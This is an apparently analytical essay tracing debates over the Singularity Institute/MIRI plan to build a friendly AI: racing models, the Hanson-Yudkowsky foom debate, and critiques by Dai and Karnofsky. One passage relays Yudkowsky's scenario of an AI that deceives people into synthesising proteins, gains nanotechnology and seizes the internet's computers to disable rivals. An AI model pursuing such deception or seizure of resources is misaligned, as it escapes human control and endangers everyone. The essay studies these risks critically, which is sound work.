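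He admitted that he was generalizing from one case. A later commenter gave two reasons to think the thread was weak. Intelligent people can have different values, like the oil company executives who accept high risks to third parties. An intelligent and decent person may also work for an institution that pushes in another direction. Yudkowsky's theory, which is about people who are careless because they haven't understood the danger, doesn't cover those who understand it and carry on.

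Yvain's question has a definite answer in a simple model. The model is only an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody proposed it in the discussion. In it, the team can launch an AI whenever it likes, and the first launch by anyone settles the outcome.

- *q*(*t*) is the chance that the team's AI turns out well if the team launches after *t* years of safety work.
- λ is the yearly rate at which a rival launches. With λ = 0.1, a rival launches after ten years on average.
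- *r* is the chance that the rival's AI turns out well.

The chance that no rival has launched by year *t* is e^(−λ*t*). The overall chance of a good outcome is therefore

*V*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*) *q*(*t*) + (1 − e^(−λ*t*)) *r*.

Now suppose the team considers waiting a little longer. If no rival launches in the meantime, its own AI becomes safer at the rate *q*′(*t*). If a rival does launch, the team exchanges its own chance, *q*(*t*), for the rival's, *r*. Differentiating *V* gives e^(−λ*t*) [*q*′(*t*) − λ(*q*(*t*) − *r*)], so waiting pays while

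*q*′(*t*) > λ(*q*(*t*) − *r*).

Suppose *q*(*t*) = 0.9(1 − e^(−*t*/10)). The team's chance of success then starts at zero, reaches about 9 per cent after one year and 57 per cent after ten, and never exceeds 90 per cent. Let *r* be 0.05.

| Rival's yearly rate, λ | Best wait | Chance that the team's AI turns out well at launch | Chance that a rival launches first | Overall chance of a good outcome |
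|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | about 15 years | 70% | 37% | 46% |
| 0.1 | about 7.5 years | 47% | 53% | 25% |
| 0.3 | about 3.5 years | 26% | 64% | 13% |

At the two faster rates, the team should launch even though its AI is more likely than not to end in disaster, because the alternative is a rival's AI with a 95 per cent chance of disaster. Yudkowsky's 2002 rule, to go ahead only when he knew it was safe, would forbid all three launches.

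Misjudging the competition lowers a team's chances less than one might expect. A team that waits 7.5 years because it thinks λ is 0.1, when it is 0.3, has an overall chance of 9 per cent instead of 13. If the team makes the opposite mistake, thinking λ is 0.3 when it is 0.1, its chance is 20 per cent instead of 25.

Misjudging its own progress can be much worse. Suppose that *q* stays at zero until the team passes some threshold of understanding, as Nesov's key suggests. Before the threshold, *V*(*t*) equals (1 − e^(−λ*t*))*r*, which is less than *r*. However close the rivals are, the team would do better never to launch than to launch this early, because its own launch is certain to fail while a rival might be lucky.

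But the threshold doesn't make patient research effective. Suppose the team needs ten years to reach it, and *q* then rises as before. With λ at 0.1, the team has a 37 per cent chance of reaching the threshold before a rival launches, and the overall chance of a good outcome is 12 per cent. With λ at 0.3, it has a 5 per cent chance of doing so, and its programme raises the overall chance from 5 per cent to 5.4 per cent. Legg would be right that the Institute's work hardly mattered, even though Yudkowsky would also be right not to rush.

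The model's most serious omission is the possibility that the team may be unable to launch anything. In 2008 the Institute had no AGI and no design for one. Suppose it had a one-in-ten chance of ever being able to build an AGI. With smooth progress and λ at 0.3, the best plan for launching would add less than one percentage point to the 5 per cent chance that humanity would have anyway. Raising *r*, the safety of the rival's AI, by one percentage point would do more good. This is the best argument for Legg's advice. It depends on whether outsiders can raise *r*, though, and Nesov doubted that anyone could do so by small steps.

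The model also keeps λ fixed. Real rivals might speed up when they hear of a competitor, an effect that later models of strategic races include, and the team's own published research might help them. Cheaper computing would also raise λ. In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky joked about a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", by which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. The model also assumes that the team knows *q*, the number Yudkowsky had got most badly wrong.

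Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a reason to hurry that doesn't depend on rivals. His calculation counts only the interests of people already alive, all of whom will otherwise die. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, a newsletter on AI research, quotes his advice for cases where the initial risk is low, which is to launch as soon as possible unless safety research is advancing exceptionally fast. In that case, a delay of a couple of months may be justified.

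Bostrom cautioned in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that any final judgement would have to consider other important factors. The most obvious is the effect on people not yet born, who would lose their chance to exist if a catastrophe happened but would lose little from a delay. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, called the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

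Even people who agree about the risk may choose different launch dates. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* found that a risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk. Spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the danger. In the illustration, better techniques raise *r*, but they may also raise λ by encouraging a project to launch when it would otherwise have waited. Anyone following Legg's advice would have to watch for this.

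### Could one team outrun the world?

Legg and Yudkowsky both assumed that the first powerful AGI would probably decide the outcome. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, disputed this in a blog debate with Yudkowsky in late 2008. The Institute, by then called MIRI, later collected the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for a sudden explosion of ability. They disagreed mainly about whether the takeoff would be local, with one project pulling far ahead of everyone else, or global, with the whole economy speeding up together.

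Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another and plans to spend millions on doing so. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements to itself. Once its costs have fallen far enough, it plans to expand suddenly and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, no more than three such episodes of mutual improvement in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

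His real-world example was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help their makers build better tools. He then led a skilled team that built them. In 1968 they showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and email. Few people have ever understood a coming technology so early or in such detail. Yet the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up.

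Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some vital idea, or that traveling through time to see modern software would have helped him much. Most tools need a few large insights and thousands of small ones, and the small ones usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If AGI is like this, even a brilliant small team can't build it alone.

Hanson's argument that a careful small team can't outrun the rest of the world applies to careless teams too. Someone persuaded by it should give up trying to build the first AI, but should also worry much less about who does. The Institute, by contrast, expected insight to count for more than money, so it had to fear any other small group that might find the same insights first.

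Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's process was not recursive enough. By recursion he meant how quickly a competitor's output becomes a resource for its further work. Better software helped Engelbart's engineers but did not change their brains, and every improvement still had to come from those brains. An AI that improved its own design would not have that limit. In terms of Yudkowsky's earlier calculation, each of Engelbart's improvements led to less than one further improvement, so the chain died out. Yudkowsky's precedent for success was the human brain, which let one species take over the planet. Hanson was not sure he understood the point about recursion, and did not see why AIs should build on their own successes more than human teams did.

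Neither precedent settles the question. Engelbart's failure shows that a head start in tools for people doesn't always grow. Human evolution shows that a change in the thinker can be decisive, but it took millions of years and other apes couldn't copy the result, whereas an AI project's rivals can hire its staff and read its papers. One of Legg's fellow commenters expected gradual progress, in which researchers would build an AI with an IQ of 10, then 20, then 30, and would make many small mistakes with weak AIs before they could make a fatal one with a strong AI.

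Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls away from the rest. Gaps grow when a winner can use one success to get the next, when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when someone can easily seize a valuable resource. They shrink when information leaks, or when competitors share standards, buy from one another or own shares in one another. He thought these conditions explained why pioneers' advantages had shrunk over time. The form of life now on Earth seems to have eliminated all trace of any other, whereas the pioneers of farming and industry gained much smaller advantages. He attributed the trend mostly to leakier information and expected it to continue. He later wrote a post titled "Shared AI Wins".

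Yudkowsky agreed that these conditions mattered and suggested others. He wrote that competitors share more if they have the same values and care less about being first to a single great prize. Many people can use a good design at once, whereas an AI that seizes the world's poorly defended computers can also keep other AIs out of them.

Hanson pointed out that people who fear domination by one project should want more leaks and more common standards. A team that keeps its discoveries to itself makes a single winner more likely. Secrecy is sensible only if the team has a good chance of winning or thinks its discoveries would mostly help careless rivals.

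### One project or a movement

Yudkowsky preferred a local strategy, carried out by one project, to a majoritarian one, which needs most developers. His 2008 chapter gave several ways in which a small lead might let the first AI decide everything, which he called a first-mover effect:

- One AI starts improving itself and reaches superintelligence within weeks, before any other project has begun to.
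- Two AIs are close, but one learns to predict how proteins fold three days before the other. It gets nanotechnology six hours ahead and disables its rival's research.
- The first AI to take over the internet's computers keeps them from all the others.

Yudkowsky argued that such short leads sound absurd by human standards because brains are slow. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, and he thought physics would permit a brain a million times as fast, which would experience a year of thought every 31 seconds. A three-day lead would give it about 8,000 years of thinking. He imagined such a mind emailing DNA sequences to a laboratory, using payment or deception to get somebody to mix the proteins that came back, and having primitive nanotechnology about a week after it could first plan this.

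The story has many steps that could fail, and it assumes that thinking can replace most experiments. In September 2008 a reviewer of Bostrom and Cirkovic found the claims about speed implausible, but thought the argument needed only an important first-mover advantage. The reviewer thought this advantage depended only weakly on how fast an AI improved. A company or country with a lasting lead might dominate over years. But those years would give other people time to respond, and a team with years to act has less reason to bet everything on one launch.

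Yudkowsky did not dismiss the majoritarian route, such as laws that make researchers publish their plans for friendliness or punish those whose AIs cause harm. But he warned that building a movement to pass such laws takes decades and great effort, and that history books mostly record the movements that succeeded. He thought people should not start unless they were prepared to devote their whole lives to it, and that one person's life would still not be enough.

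He also gave an example of how a single success, early or late, might be enough. Institutions that could reliably tell friendly AIs from unfriendly ones could lend power to the friendly ones and take it back when necessary. He saw less promise in building AIs that chose never to grow past a fixed level. Unless these AIs could stop people from building stronger ones, they would make no difference, because somebody would eventually build a dangerous one.

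Yudkowsky thought the Institute could switch to helping the majority if no sudden jump in ability came. Its technical work would transfer, but a movement also needs public trust and government support, and a team that has worked privately for ten years will have little of either. Yudkowsky himself says a majoritarian strategy takes decades, so a team that switches after discovering that progress is gradual may start too late.

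### Whom the Institute wanted to hire

A plan that depends on a few people having deep insights needs extraordinary people. Around 2010 a critic told Yudkowsky to stop recruiting from the readers of his website and to look at Google, Intel, IBM and DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department. Yudkowsky answered that this was not nearly high-end enough. He wanted winners of the International Mathematical Olympiad and of programming olympiads, other young prodigies, and older people with outstanding records. He hoped for a very small group with as many kinds of genius as possible. No profession taught the skills he needed, so he looked for proof of talent and fast learning. He thought a job advertisement would be useless and that the website was the closest thing to one he could get.

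A doctoral student who had met many olympiad stars doubted the test, because olympiad problems are small and have known answers. Research requires people to build up a body of work, notice connections between theories and predict which direction will produce results, and the stars were not always good at that. He had also met brilliant people at Google, which had far more money to compete for the same recruits.

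The participants then discussed whether Google or the Institute was more likely to build an AGI. Google would have to decide to try, assemble a team and succeed, while the Institute had already decided to try. But a large enough advantage in the later steps could make up for Google's lower chance of trying. If the Institute was certain to try and had a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding, Google would be equally likely to build an AGI if it had a 5 per cent chance of trying and a 2 per cent chance of succeeding if it tried. One participant thought, with very low confidence, that Google was more likely to build one.

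Critics also asked to see some mathematics. Yudkowsky said that publishing his work on decision theory mattered less to him than finishing a book on rationality, which he hoped would attract the right people. He didn't want researchers working directly on friendly AI to spend time satisfying academic journals, and he might keep some results secret. One reader replied that a few excellent technical papers would appeal to a one-in-a-million mathematician far more than a popular book. The papers would also have let outsiders judge the work. Without them, a prodigy deciding whether to join had to rely mostly on Yudkowsky's own opinion of its progress.

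## 2011–2013: Could a small, secret team know that its design was safe?

Anyone who joined the Institute had to take much of its progress on trust, and the team itself might not be much better able to judge it. If the team worked for ten years and arrived at a design that every member believed was friendly, it would still have to decide whether that belief was reliable enough to act on. If it had kept its work secret, it could not ask anyone else.

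Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had published an attack on the remote-login protocol SSH2, had argued against the Institute's plan since 2004. After the Institute published a strategic plan in 2011, he asked how talented a team would have to be before its attempt to build a friendly AI did more good than harm. The team might create an unfriendly AI by accident while experimenting. Mistakes in its philosophy, theory or code might lead it to build one that it believed was friendly. It might also leak discoveries that helped others, or set off an arms race.

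Carl Shulman, one of the Institute's researchers, doubted that talent was the right thing to measure, since a more talented team is more likely both to succeed and to cause a disaster. He cared more about how the members reasoned, what motivated them and what kind of organization they worked in. He also thought a small team had an advantage over a large field because it could stop. Wei Dai (2013), in *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, quoted his argument that a team with very high standards of proof would abandon any design it could not show to be safe, so a failed project would usually end with no AI at all.

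### Proofs that turn out to be wrong

Dai feared something that stopping could not prevent. The team might prove that its design was safe, and the proof might be wrong.

Cryptographers know this problem well. To prove a system secure, they first define what an attacker can do and what counts as breaking the system. They then show that anyone who broke it within those limits could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is very hard. Such a proof may fail because its reasoning contains a mistake, or because a real attacker does something the definition left out, such as timing how long the computer takes to answer. Dai pointed out that researchers were still making both kinds of mistake after decades of work on such proofs. He thought proving an AGI friendly would be much harder, and a team in a race would not have decades to improve its methods.

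One reader asked Dai why he compared friendliness with cryptography, when proofs that ordinary algorithms are correct seem to fail much less often. Dai replied that programmers can run an algorithm and throw it away if it gives wrong answers, so they seldom try to prove something false. It is also easier to define a correct algorithm than a secure system. He thought friendliness was worse than security in both respects, because nobody can safely run a superintelligence to see whether it turns on its makers, and people do not agree on what friendliness means.

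The computer-assisted proof that Yudkowsky wanted in 2008 would not have removed this danger. A computer can check that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, but not whether the definition the proof starts from describes what people care about. That definition was the part Dai trusted least.

### Philosophy on a deadline

The definition would depend on philosophy, because a friendly AI design has to assume something about what makes an outcome good and what counts as a rational decision. An AI that reshapes the world may make those assumptions permanent, yet philosophers have fully settled almost none of their important questions. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, Dai asked how a small team could expect to do better in the time available. He was taking the outside view, which means judging a project by how similar projects turned out. Yudkowsky himself had recommended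 it for problems where people tend to be too optimistic and run into unforeseen trouble.

A reader objected that this record is unfair to philosophy, because once people solve a philosophical problem they call it science. Galileo and Newton thought of themselves as philosophers. Dai replied that the solved problems were the ones whose answers people could check by proof or experiment, and that the problems in a friendly AI design did not seem to allow such checks. The reader thought nobody could tell in advance which problems would be easy.

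Yudkowsky expected the true answers to fit on a page or less once people had cleared up their confusions. Dai answered that a short answer can be very hard to find. For example, whether P equals NP is a yes-or-no question, but it remains a famous unsolved problem in computer science. Philosophers also have no agreed way to show that an answer is right. Dai knew of no better method than letting many people look for flaws in an idea and for better alternatives, and slowly gaining confidence in the idea as they failed to find any.

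Yudkowsky thought other philosophers' failures were weak evidence about his own chances, because their methods were so unlike his. He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who had reached the same view of free will. Dai worried that Yudkowsky would take on philosophical problems and "solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly," not that he would fail and waste his donors' money. Yudkowsky had often said that he had solved metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and what could make them true. Dai had read the solution and written several posts about why it didn't satisfy him. Dai added that the people who first proposed utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory had also missed problems that others found later.

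Yudkowsky's belief that his methods were better is a poor reason to skip the outside criticism that would test it. He may have been right, but almost every founder of a new school of thought believes the same, and most have been wrong.

Another participant questioned whether the team had to solve these problems. It might instead build an AI that pursued whatever people would want if they had thought for longer, and that left them in control in the meantime. Dai thought it would be just as hard to define "thought longer" or "remain in control". The participant replied that people can achieve many things they cannot formally define. If the participant was right, a team could postpone most of the philosophy, and Dai's argument would apply to a much smaller set of assumptions. Dai also doubted that the team would have time to postpone it, because developers who thought their own values were simple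 would not wait for anyone else.

### Biases and safeguards

The Institute's supporters could answer that even if building a friendly AI looked too risky, further research might show otherwise, so someone should investigate before giving up. Wei Dai (2012), in *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, found this reasonable but thought that even an investigation could be dangerous. The team might overestimate its own abilities. After years of work, it might be unwilling to abandon the project and waste that effort. Its members might grow attached to their status as the people building friendly AI. If most of them decided to give up, a few might leave with the dangerous knowledge and start their own AGI project.

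Readers discussed which weaknesses mattered most. One thought that a researcher who is perfectly rational 99 per cent of the time but has occasional fits of rage could be more dangerous than a steadier colleague who is slightly less rational on average. Another thought biases about status were the worst. It would also be hard to avoid the problem through recruitment, because the people who understand friendly AI best are likely to be the most attached to working on it.

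They suggested several safeguards:

- A separate team could judge whether the project was feasible. Its members would not go on to build the AI, so they would have less reason to approve it. Dai thought there were probably better uses for the money, but a reader pointed out that sceptical donors might prefer to fund this.
- Hostile testers could try to break the design. At least one group that wrote software for NASA had testers who were semi-antagonistic towards its programmers.
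- One team could argue that a design was feasible while another argued that it wasn't, and they could then swap sides.
- Dozens of teams could submit rival designs and attack one another's, with outside researchers joining in. Cryptographers choose standard algorithms this way. Dai liked this model best but doubted that a friendly AI project would have enough people or money for it.

Duplicate work can also show roughly how many mistakes remain. Publishers sometimes give the same book to two proofreaders. Suppose the first finds 20 errors and the second finds 15, with 12 on both lists. The second found 12 of the first one's 20 errors, which suggests that the second catches about 60 per cent of all errors. If so, the book has about 15/0.6 = 25 errors. The two proofreaders have found 23 between them, so about two are left.

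This works only if the proofreaders make their mistakes independently. If both overlook the same kind of error, their lists will agree closely and the book will seem cleaner than it is. A reader quoted a 1997 paper by Hatton, *Are N Average Software Versions Better than 1 Good Version?*, on the same problem in aviation. Engineers sometimes have separate groups write the same program, then use the answer that most versions give. If three versions each fail once in a hundred cases and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million. But a well-known experiment had found that programmers who work separately tend to make some of the same mistakes, so joint failures are more common than that. Hatton still concluded from the available data that several average versions were significantly better than one good one.

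Independent teams are therefore worth having, but they can't make the risk as tiny as multiplying their failure rates would suggest. Members of a friendly AI team would probably share philosophical views as well as programming habits, because Yudkowsky was recruiting largely through his own website and his researchers would have learned much of their philosophy from the same essays.

Dai thought there must be an upper limit to how confident a small, secret team could rationally be in its design. He did not know how to calculate the limit and said he could only make it up. A simple example with invented numbers shows why one might exist. Suppose a design has a 50 per cent chance of containing a fatal flaw. Suppose also that 20 per cent of such flaws depend on assumptions that everyone in the team shares, so none of them will ever notice those. Each reviewer has an even chance of catching any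 other flaw. If *n* reviewers find nothing wrong, the chance that the design is still fatally flawed is

(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ) / (1.2 + 0.8 × 0.5ⁿ).

That is about 38 per cent with one reviewer, 23 per cent with three and just under 17 per cent with ten. A thousand more reviewers from the same team would hardly change it. To reduce it much further, the team needs reviewers who do not share its assumptions, and a secret team has cut itself off from most of them.

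Every safeguard on the list also takes money or time. Dai estimated that they would at least double the resources the project needed and slow it down relative to people who did not care about friendliness. One reader imagined a future in which researchers prove a theory of friendly AI by 2050, and governments can afford an ordinary AGI in 2090 but not a friendly one until 2120. He thought it very likely that one government would refuse to wait thirty years. Another reader replied that nobody clever enough to build an AGI would choose to die with everyone else. But proving one design friendly would not prove every other design fatal, so an impatient government could still convince itself that its own AI would be safe.

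### Muehlhauser's answer

In the discussion of *How can we ensure that a Friendly AI team will be sane enough?*, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Institute, said he had no special solution and that the Institute was still years away from recruiting such a team. He was less confident than Yudkowsky that the Institute should ever try to build the AI, and he thought a non-profit had only a slim chance of building a friendly AI before somebody else built an AGI.

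That makes an overconfident launch by the Institute much less likely, but it also removes much of the original reason for the research. Muehlhauser had other reasons. He expected the Institute to learn from the work how hard friendliness was, which parts a company such as Google could help with and which results were too dangerous to publish. He compared this to starting a business, where founders eventually learn more from building the product than from further analysis. Dai thought it was an inefficient way to get information. He also worried that the Institute would be unable to stop the research if it decided the work was dangerous, because outsiders attracted by the mathematics might continue it.

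Dai wanted the Institute to publish its reasoning so that outsiders could find the mistakes. Muehlhauser agreed in principle but admitted that strategy meetings quickly turned to arguments that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known for at least five years and, as far as he knew, nobody had written down. He had tried many ways to get them written. He also thought that talking for an hour each with a couple of well-informed people improved his thinking more than spending four hours writing for casual readers. He may well have been right, but well-informed friends of the Institute were also the people most likely to miss the same mistakes it did.

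### Nearly friendly

Muehlhauser also argued that even if friendliness was extremely hard to achieve, people would prefer an AI that had received 120 points of safety effort to one that had received 40. Shane Legg had relied on the same idea in 2008, when he advised making the first powerful AGI as safe as possible.

Dai was not sure that they would. An indifferent AI, such as the standard example of one that turns everything into paperclips, would kill everybody but leave a universe with almost no suffering. An AI that nearly shares human values would care about people and keep them around, so a mistake in its values could be much worse for them than death. Dai pictured all possible designs as points in a space, with similar designs close together. A team that aims at a friendly AI and misses will probably land near it, and he thought the designs that cause outcomes worse than extinction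 were also near it. A careless team is likely to land much further away.

The designers may give the AI the wrong values by leaving out an important one, including a false one or combining the right ones in the wrong proportions. An AI with perfect values may also apply them badly. One reader imagined an AI that was wrong about which computer programs were conscious. It might fill the universe with simulated people who seemed happy but felt nothing, or make real people endure hardship for the sake of programs that only seemed to have feelings.

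Suppose extinction is worth 0, a friendly AI is worth 1 and a near miss is worth −*H*. A careful project has a 20 per cent chance of success and a 5 per cent chance of a near miss. A careless one has a 5 per cent chance of success by luck. Otherwise, both cause extinction. The careful project is then worth 0.2 − 0.05*H* and the careless one 0.05. If a near miss is more than three times as bad as success is good (*H* > 3), the careless project is the better choice, even though it is only a quarter as likely to succeed.

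These numbers are invented too, and nobody knows the real ones. The picture of a space of designs illustrates the argument but does not show that terrible designs lie near good ones, or how often a careful team would build one by mistake. Muehlhauser thought the question deserved more analysis, though perhaps not in public. In October 2013 he hoped the Institute's technical research would show, among other things, how many "worse-than-paperclipping" AIs there were around the friendly ones, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014).

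Dai suggested research to prepare for the possibility that people might have to launch an AI that was not quite friendly in order to prevent something worse. Researchers would then look for designs that fail harmlessly, which may be very different from the kind Yudkowsky was looking for, one that succeeded completely.

### Karnofsky's critique

Donors had begun asking GiveWell, which evaluates charities, about the Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, GiveWell's co-executive director, Karnofsky (2012), replied that withholding money from the Institute would probably advance its mission more than donating.

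Karnofsky's first objection went further than Dai's. He imagined that the Institute had a formal argument that its AI was friendly, checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people. Even then, he thought that switching the AI on would have more than a 90 per cent chance of leading to an outcome as bad as unfriendly AI. The programmers might have written down their values wrongly, or written them down correctly without foreseeing that those values would lead to catastrophe. The AI might also have a flawed picture of the world that became apparent only after it had begun to change things. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. His main reason was that complicated plans usually fail when people can't test and correct them as they go.

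Karnofsky thought it would be safer to use a very intelligent machine as a tool than as an agent. Google Maps is a tool because it compares possible routes and displays the best one, but leaves the driving to the user. An agent works out the best action and then carries it out. A tool would have no aim that it could advance by deceiving anyone. People could ask a very capable tool to help them design a safe agent, and could examine its predictions before they let anything act. He argued that the Institute was promoting the more dangerous kind of AI by encouraging others to build friendly agents.

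Discussing a similar idea earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that even a machine that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide which information to look for, how to choose among possible answers and how to improve its own code. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it didn't explain why existing software manages without such goals. Muehlhauser later described tool AI as the kind of idea people have about safe AI before they work through the details and notice the complications.

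Others told Karnofsky that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rival teams. He replied that a person so hungry for power would also ignore any theory of friendliness, because it would slow the project down. In that case, he argued, the world would need security measures to stop that person, and the Institute's mathematics would not help. Karnofsky was too optimistic about how long people would be content with tools, since developers have turned language models that mostly answered questions into agents that act for their users. But his reply still applies, because a developer who is in too much of a hurry to settle for a tool may also ignore a safety theory.

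Karnofsky also thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the Institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. He compared some of the Institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet existed. The Institute's theory has played little part in building the most capable AI systems of the 2020s, but their developers do worry about what goals the systems have, so the distinction has proved more relevant than he expected.

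The rest of his critique concerned the organization. Its members seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements that supported this. They had passed up chances to test themselves, such as inventing something useful that outsiders could recognize as impressive. In 2009 a thief had taken $118,803 from the Institute, more than a fifth of that year's budget. The lack of tests is more serious than the weak financial controls, which do not show that anyone's mathematics is wrong. A team that has never compared its judgement with results cannot know how far to trust that judgement when it concludes that a design is safe.

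Muehlhauser read a draft of the criticism and largely accepted it. He said the complaints were either correct, especially those about the Institute's past competence, or mistaken for reasons the Institute had never clearly explained in writing. Karnofsky counted this answer in the Institute's favour. In its plan *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, the Institute proposed to ask university department heads and experienced researchers how to run a team for advanced technical research. It was also handing its rationality training to a separate organization so it could concentrate on AI safety.

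### Proof or testing

In October 2013, Karnofsky and two other critics, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, met with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. They disagreed about what kind of evidence could make a team confident that its design was safe, according to the transcript from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that grew out of GiveWell.

Steinhardt thought Yudkowsky trusted formal proofs too much and statistical tests too little. Yudkowsky said he accepted what a test showed, but nothing beyond it. He would believe that the next ball drawn from a barrel had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing if 1,000 draws had produced no failures and every draw really was alike. But when a team runs an AI 10,000 times in simulation and then releases it into the world, the release is not like the earlier draws. The AI may become able to do things it could never do in the tests. It may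 also rewrite itself, and any one rewrite could permanently change its goals.

He was also suspicious of moderate confidence. If a team had a method that could make a superintelligence 90 per cent safe, he thought a little more effort would get it to 99.99999 per cent. A team stuck at 90 per cent probably had no such method and was guessing. Vladimir Nesov had made a similar argument in 2008.

Muehlhauser compared the task to sending a robot to Mars. Engineers prove some properties of the system, test other parts and add backup hardware. Steinhardt answered that space is a simple environment with little in it, and that these methods may work less well in a complicated one. Everyone agreed that a superintelligence would need far more work than a Mars rover.

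A small team can't rely on tests because, as Yudkowsky argued, a superintelligence will face conditions that the tests did not include. It can't rely on a proof either because, as Dai argued, the proof may start from a wrong assumption. Using both is better than using one, but the team can easily carry a mistaken assumption about what to prove into its choice of what to test.

### Who gave them the right?

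Even a team that was sure of its design would be deciding for everybody else. Bill Hibbard had already raised this problem in *SIAI critique* (2003), responding to Yudkowsky's claim that regulation was unnecessary because the most advanced projects would have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to get friendliness right. Hibbard thought history showed that trusting individuals' good intentions is dangerous. He expected rich and powerful people to try to use such an AI to protect their positions, and argued that the public has usually defended itself against them through mass movements and democratic politics.

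A defender of the Institute later argued that programmers would have little reason to cheat. A friendly AI would give everyone so much that its makers could gain hardly anything by making it favour them, and the extra code needed to do so might contain a bug or give them away. This argument applies to greedy programmers, but not to those who sincerely believe that their own idea of a good future is the right one.

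Dai returned to the whole debate more than a decade later. By then MIRI had given up its plan, mainly because alignment had proved so difficult. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argued that the plan had been a bad one even without that evidence. He gave five reasons:

- The Institute relied on its own new and disputed metaethics, which would have been dangerous even if the technical work had been easy.
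- A small team could not expect to find every safety problem in time, especially the "illegible" ones, which are hard to notice or to explain to the people in charge.
- At some point, success would have given a small group the power to change or destroy the world.
- Most people would not have trusted the Institute with this if they had known about it, so it would have had to break widely held ethical rules.
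- The plan encouraged others to join the race and made it harder for people who wanted a pause to get a hearing.

He argued that the problem of hidden flaws created a dilemma. A careful team would realize that it could never be confident enough to launch, so its plan was pointless, and a team that launched anyway would be reckless.

The dilemma is slightly oversimplified. Dai gave good reasons to think that a team can't make *f*, the risk from its own AI, very small. But a team that expects a rival to destroy the world only needs to make *f* smaller than *w*, the risk of waiting.

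One respondent made a case of this kind, though he said about a quarter of it was devil's advocacy. He agreed that the Institute's plan was very bad but thought its faults were unavoidable. He argued that someone would eventually build a superintelligence, and that any builder would have to rely on disputed philosophy, overlook hidden problems, give a few people enormous power and impose a risk that most of the world did not want. A large international project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, would have a more democratic procedure, but he expected its results to be no better than the Institute's and probably much worse. He also argued that somebody else would finish first if the project waited for the world to agree.

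The respondent was right that a plan should be compared with its alternatives, and Dai conceded that he should have named his own alternative in the post. Dai would have tried to delay AI while people found ways to raise human intelligence. If delay is possible, nobody has to build AI yet, so the faults are avoidable. The respondent also seems wrong to have treated all builders as equally unable to see their mistakes. A large public project could let thousands of outsiders look for mistakes, which a secret team cannot do.

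Another respondent defended the attempt, writing that a team can try to solve the problem and not build the AI if it fails. He would want the team to go ahead if it had a real solution, had checked everything three or four times and had gone through a sane and moral process to decide who would control the AI. Dai asked what that process was, since he had never seen one written down and did not see how it could fit with speed and secrecy. He didn't trust the checking either. He would have been more comfortable with thousands of first-rate researchers examining the design for years or decades, as they do when the US standards agency NIST chooses a cipher.

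The respondent thought this argument went too far, because experts can build systems that are probably quite secure even though plenty of amateurs are wrongly confident in ciphers they have invented. Experts can do this, but their confidence is justified largely because many outsiders have tried to break similar systems and published what they found. A secret team would have the expertise, but its design would not get that outside testing. Dai recalled that Yudkowsky had once said he would not flinch from trying to solve all the philosophical problems himself. Dai had asked him how anyone else would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher in the team.

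The same respondent had signed a 2025 public statement that nobody should build superintelligence without broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support. He explained that he thought no one should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, it might be right to build a safe one first. Dai would not endorse even that, because people tend to see themselves as good and careful and others as evil and reckless. This bias affects both *f* and *w*, since each team will underestimate the risk from its own AI and overestimate the risk from everyone else's. Several teams could therefore each decide that it should be the one to launch.

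MIRI's history offers some evidence about whether a small team can stop. One participant in the discussion of *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* pointed out that MIRI spent several years on confidential research, concluded that it wasn't going to work and changed course, much as Shulman had predicted. But MIRI stopped because it could not find a solution. It never had to decide what to do with a design that all its researchers believed they had proved safe, which was the case that worried Dai.

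## 2011–2026: Does research on friendly AI bring unfriendly AI closer?

A team that never switches on an AI can still do harm, because the people it trains may leave for a less careful project and somebody else may use its theorems to build an AGI. Carl Shulman's safeguard of stopping doesn't undo this, because nobody can take back a published result.

By 2012 Wei Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions, because he thought it helped unfriendly AI as much as friendly AI. One of his examples was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, which some researchers were trying to turn into a practical program. Dai suspected that it would fail because its decision theory was wrong, and that these researchers hadn't noticed. A paper explaining the mistake would help them fix it. The Institute and its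 friends also made up a large share of the people working on decision theory for AI, so their choices could matter more than they would in a bigger field.

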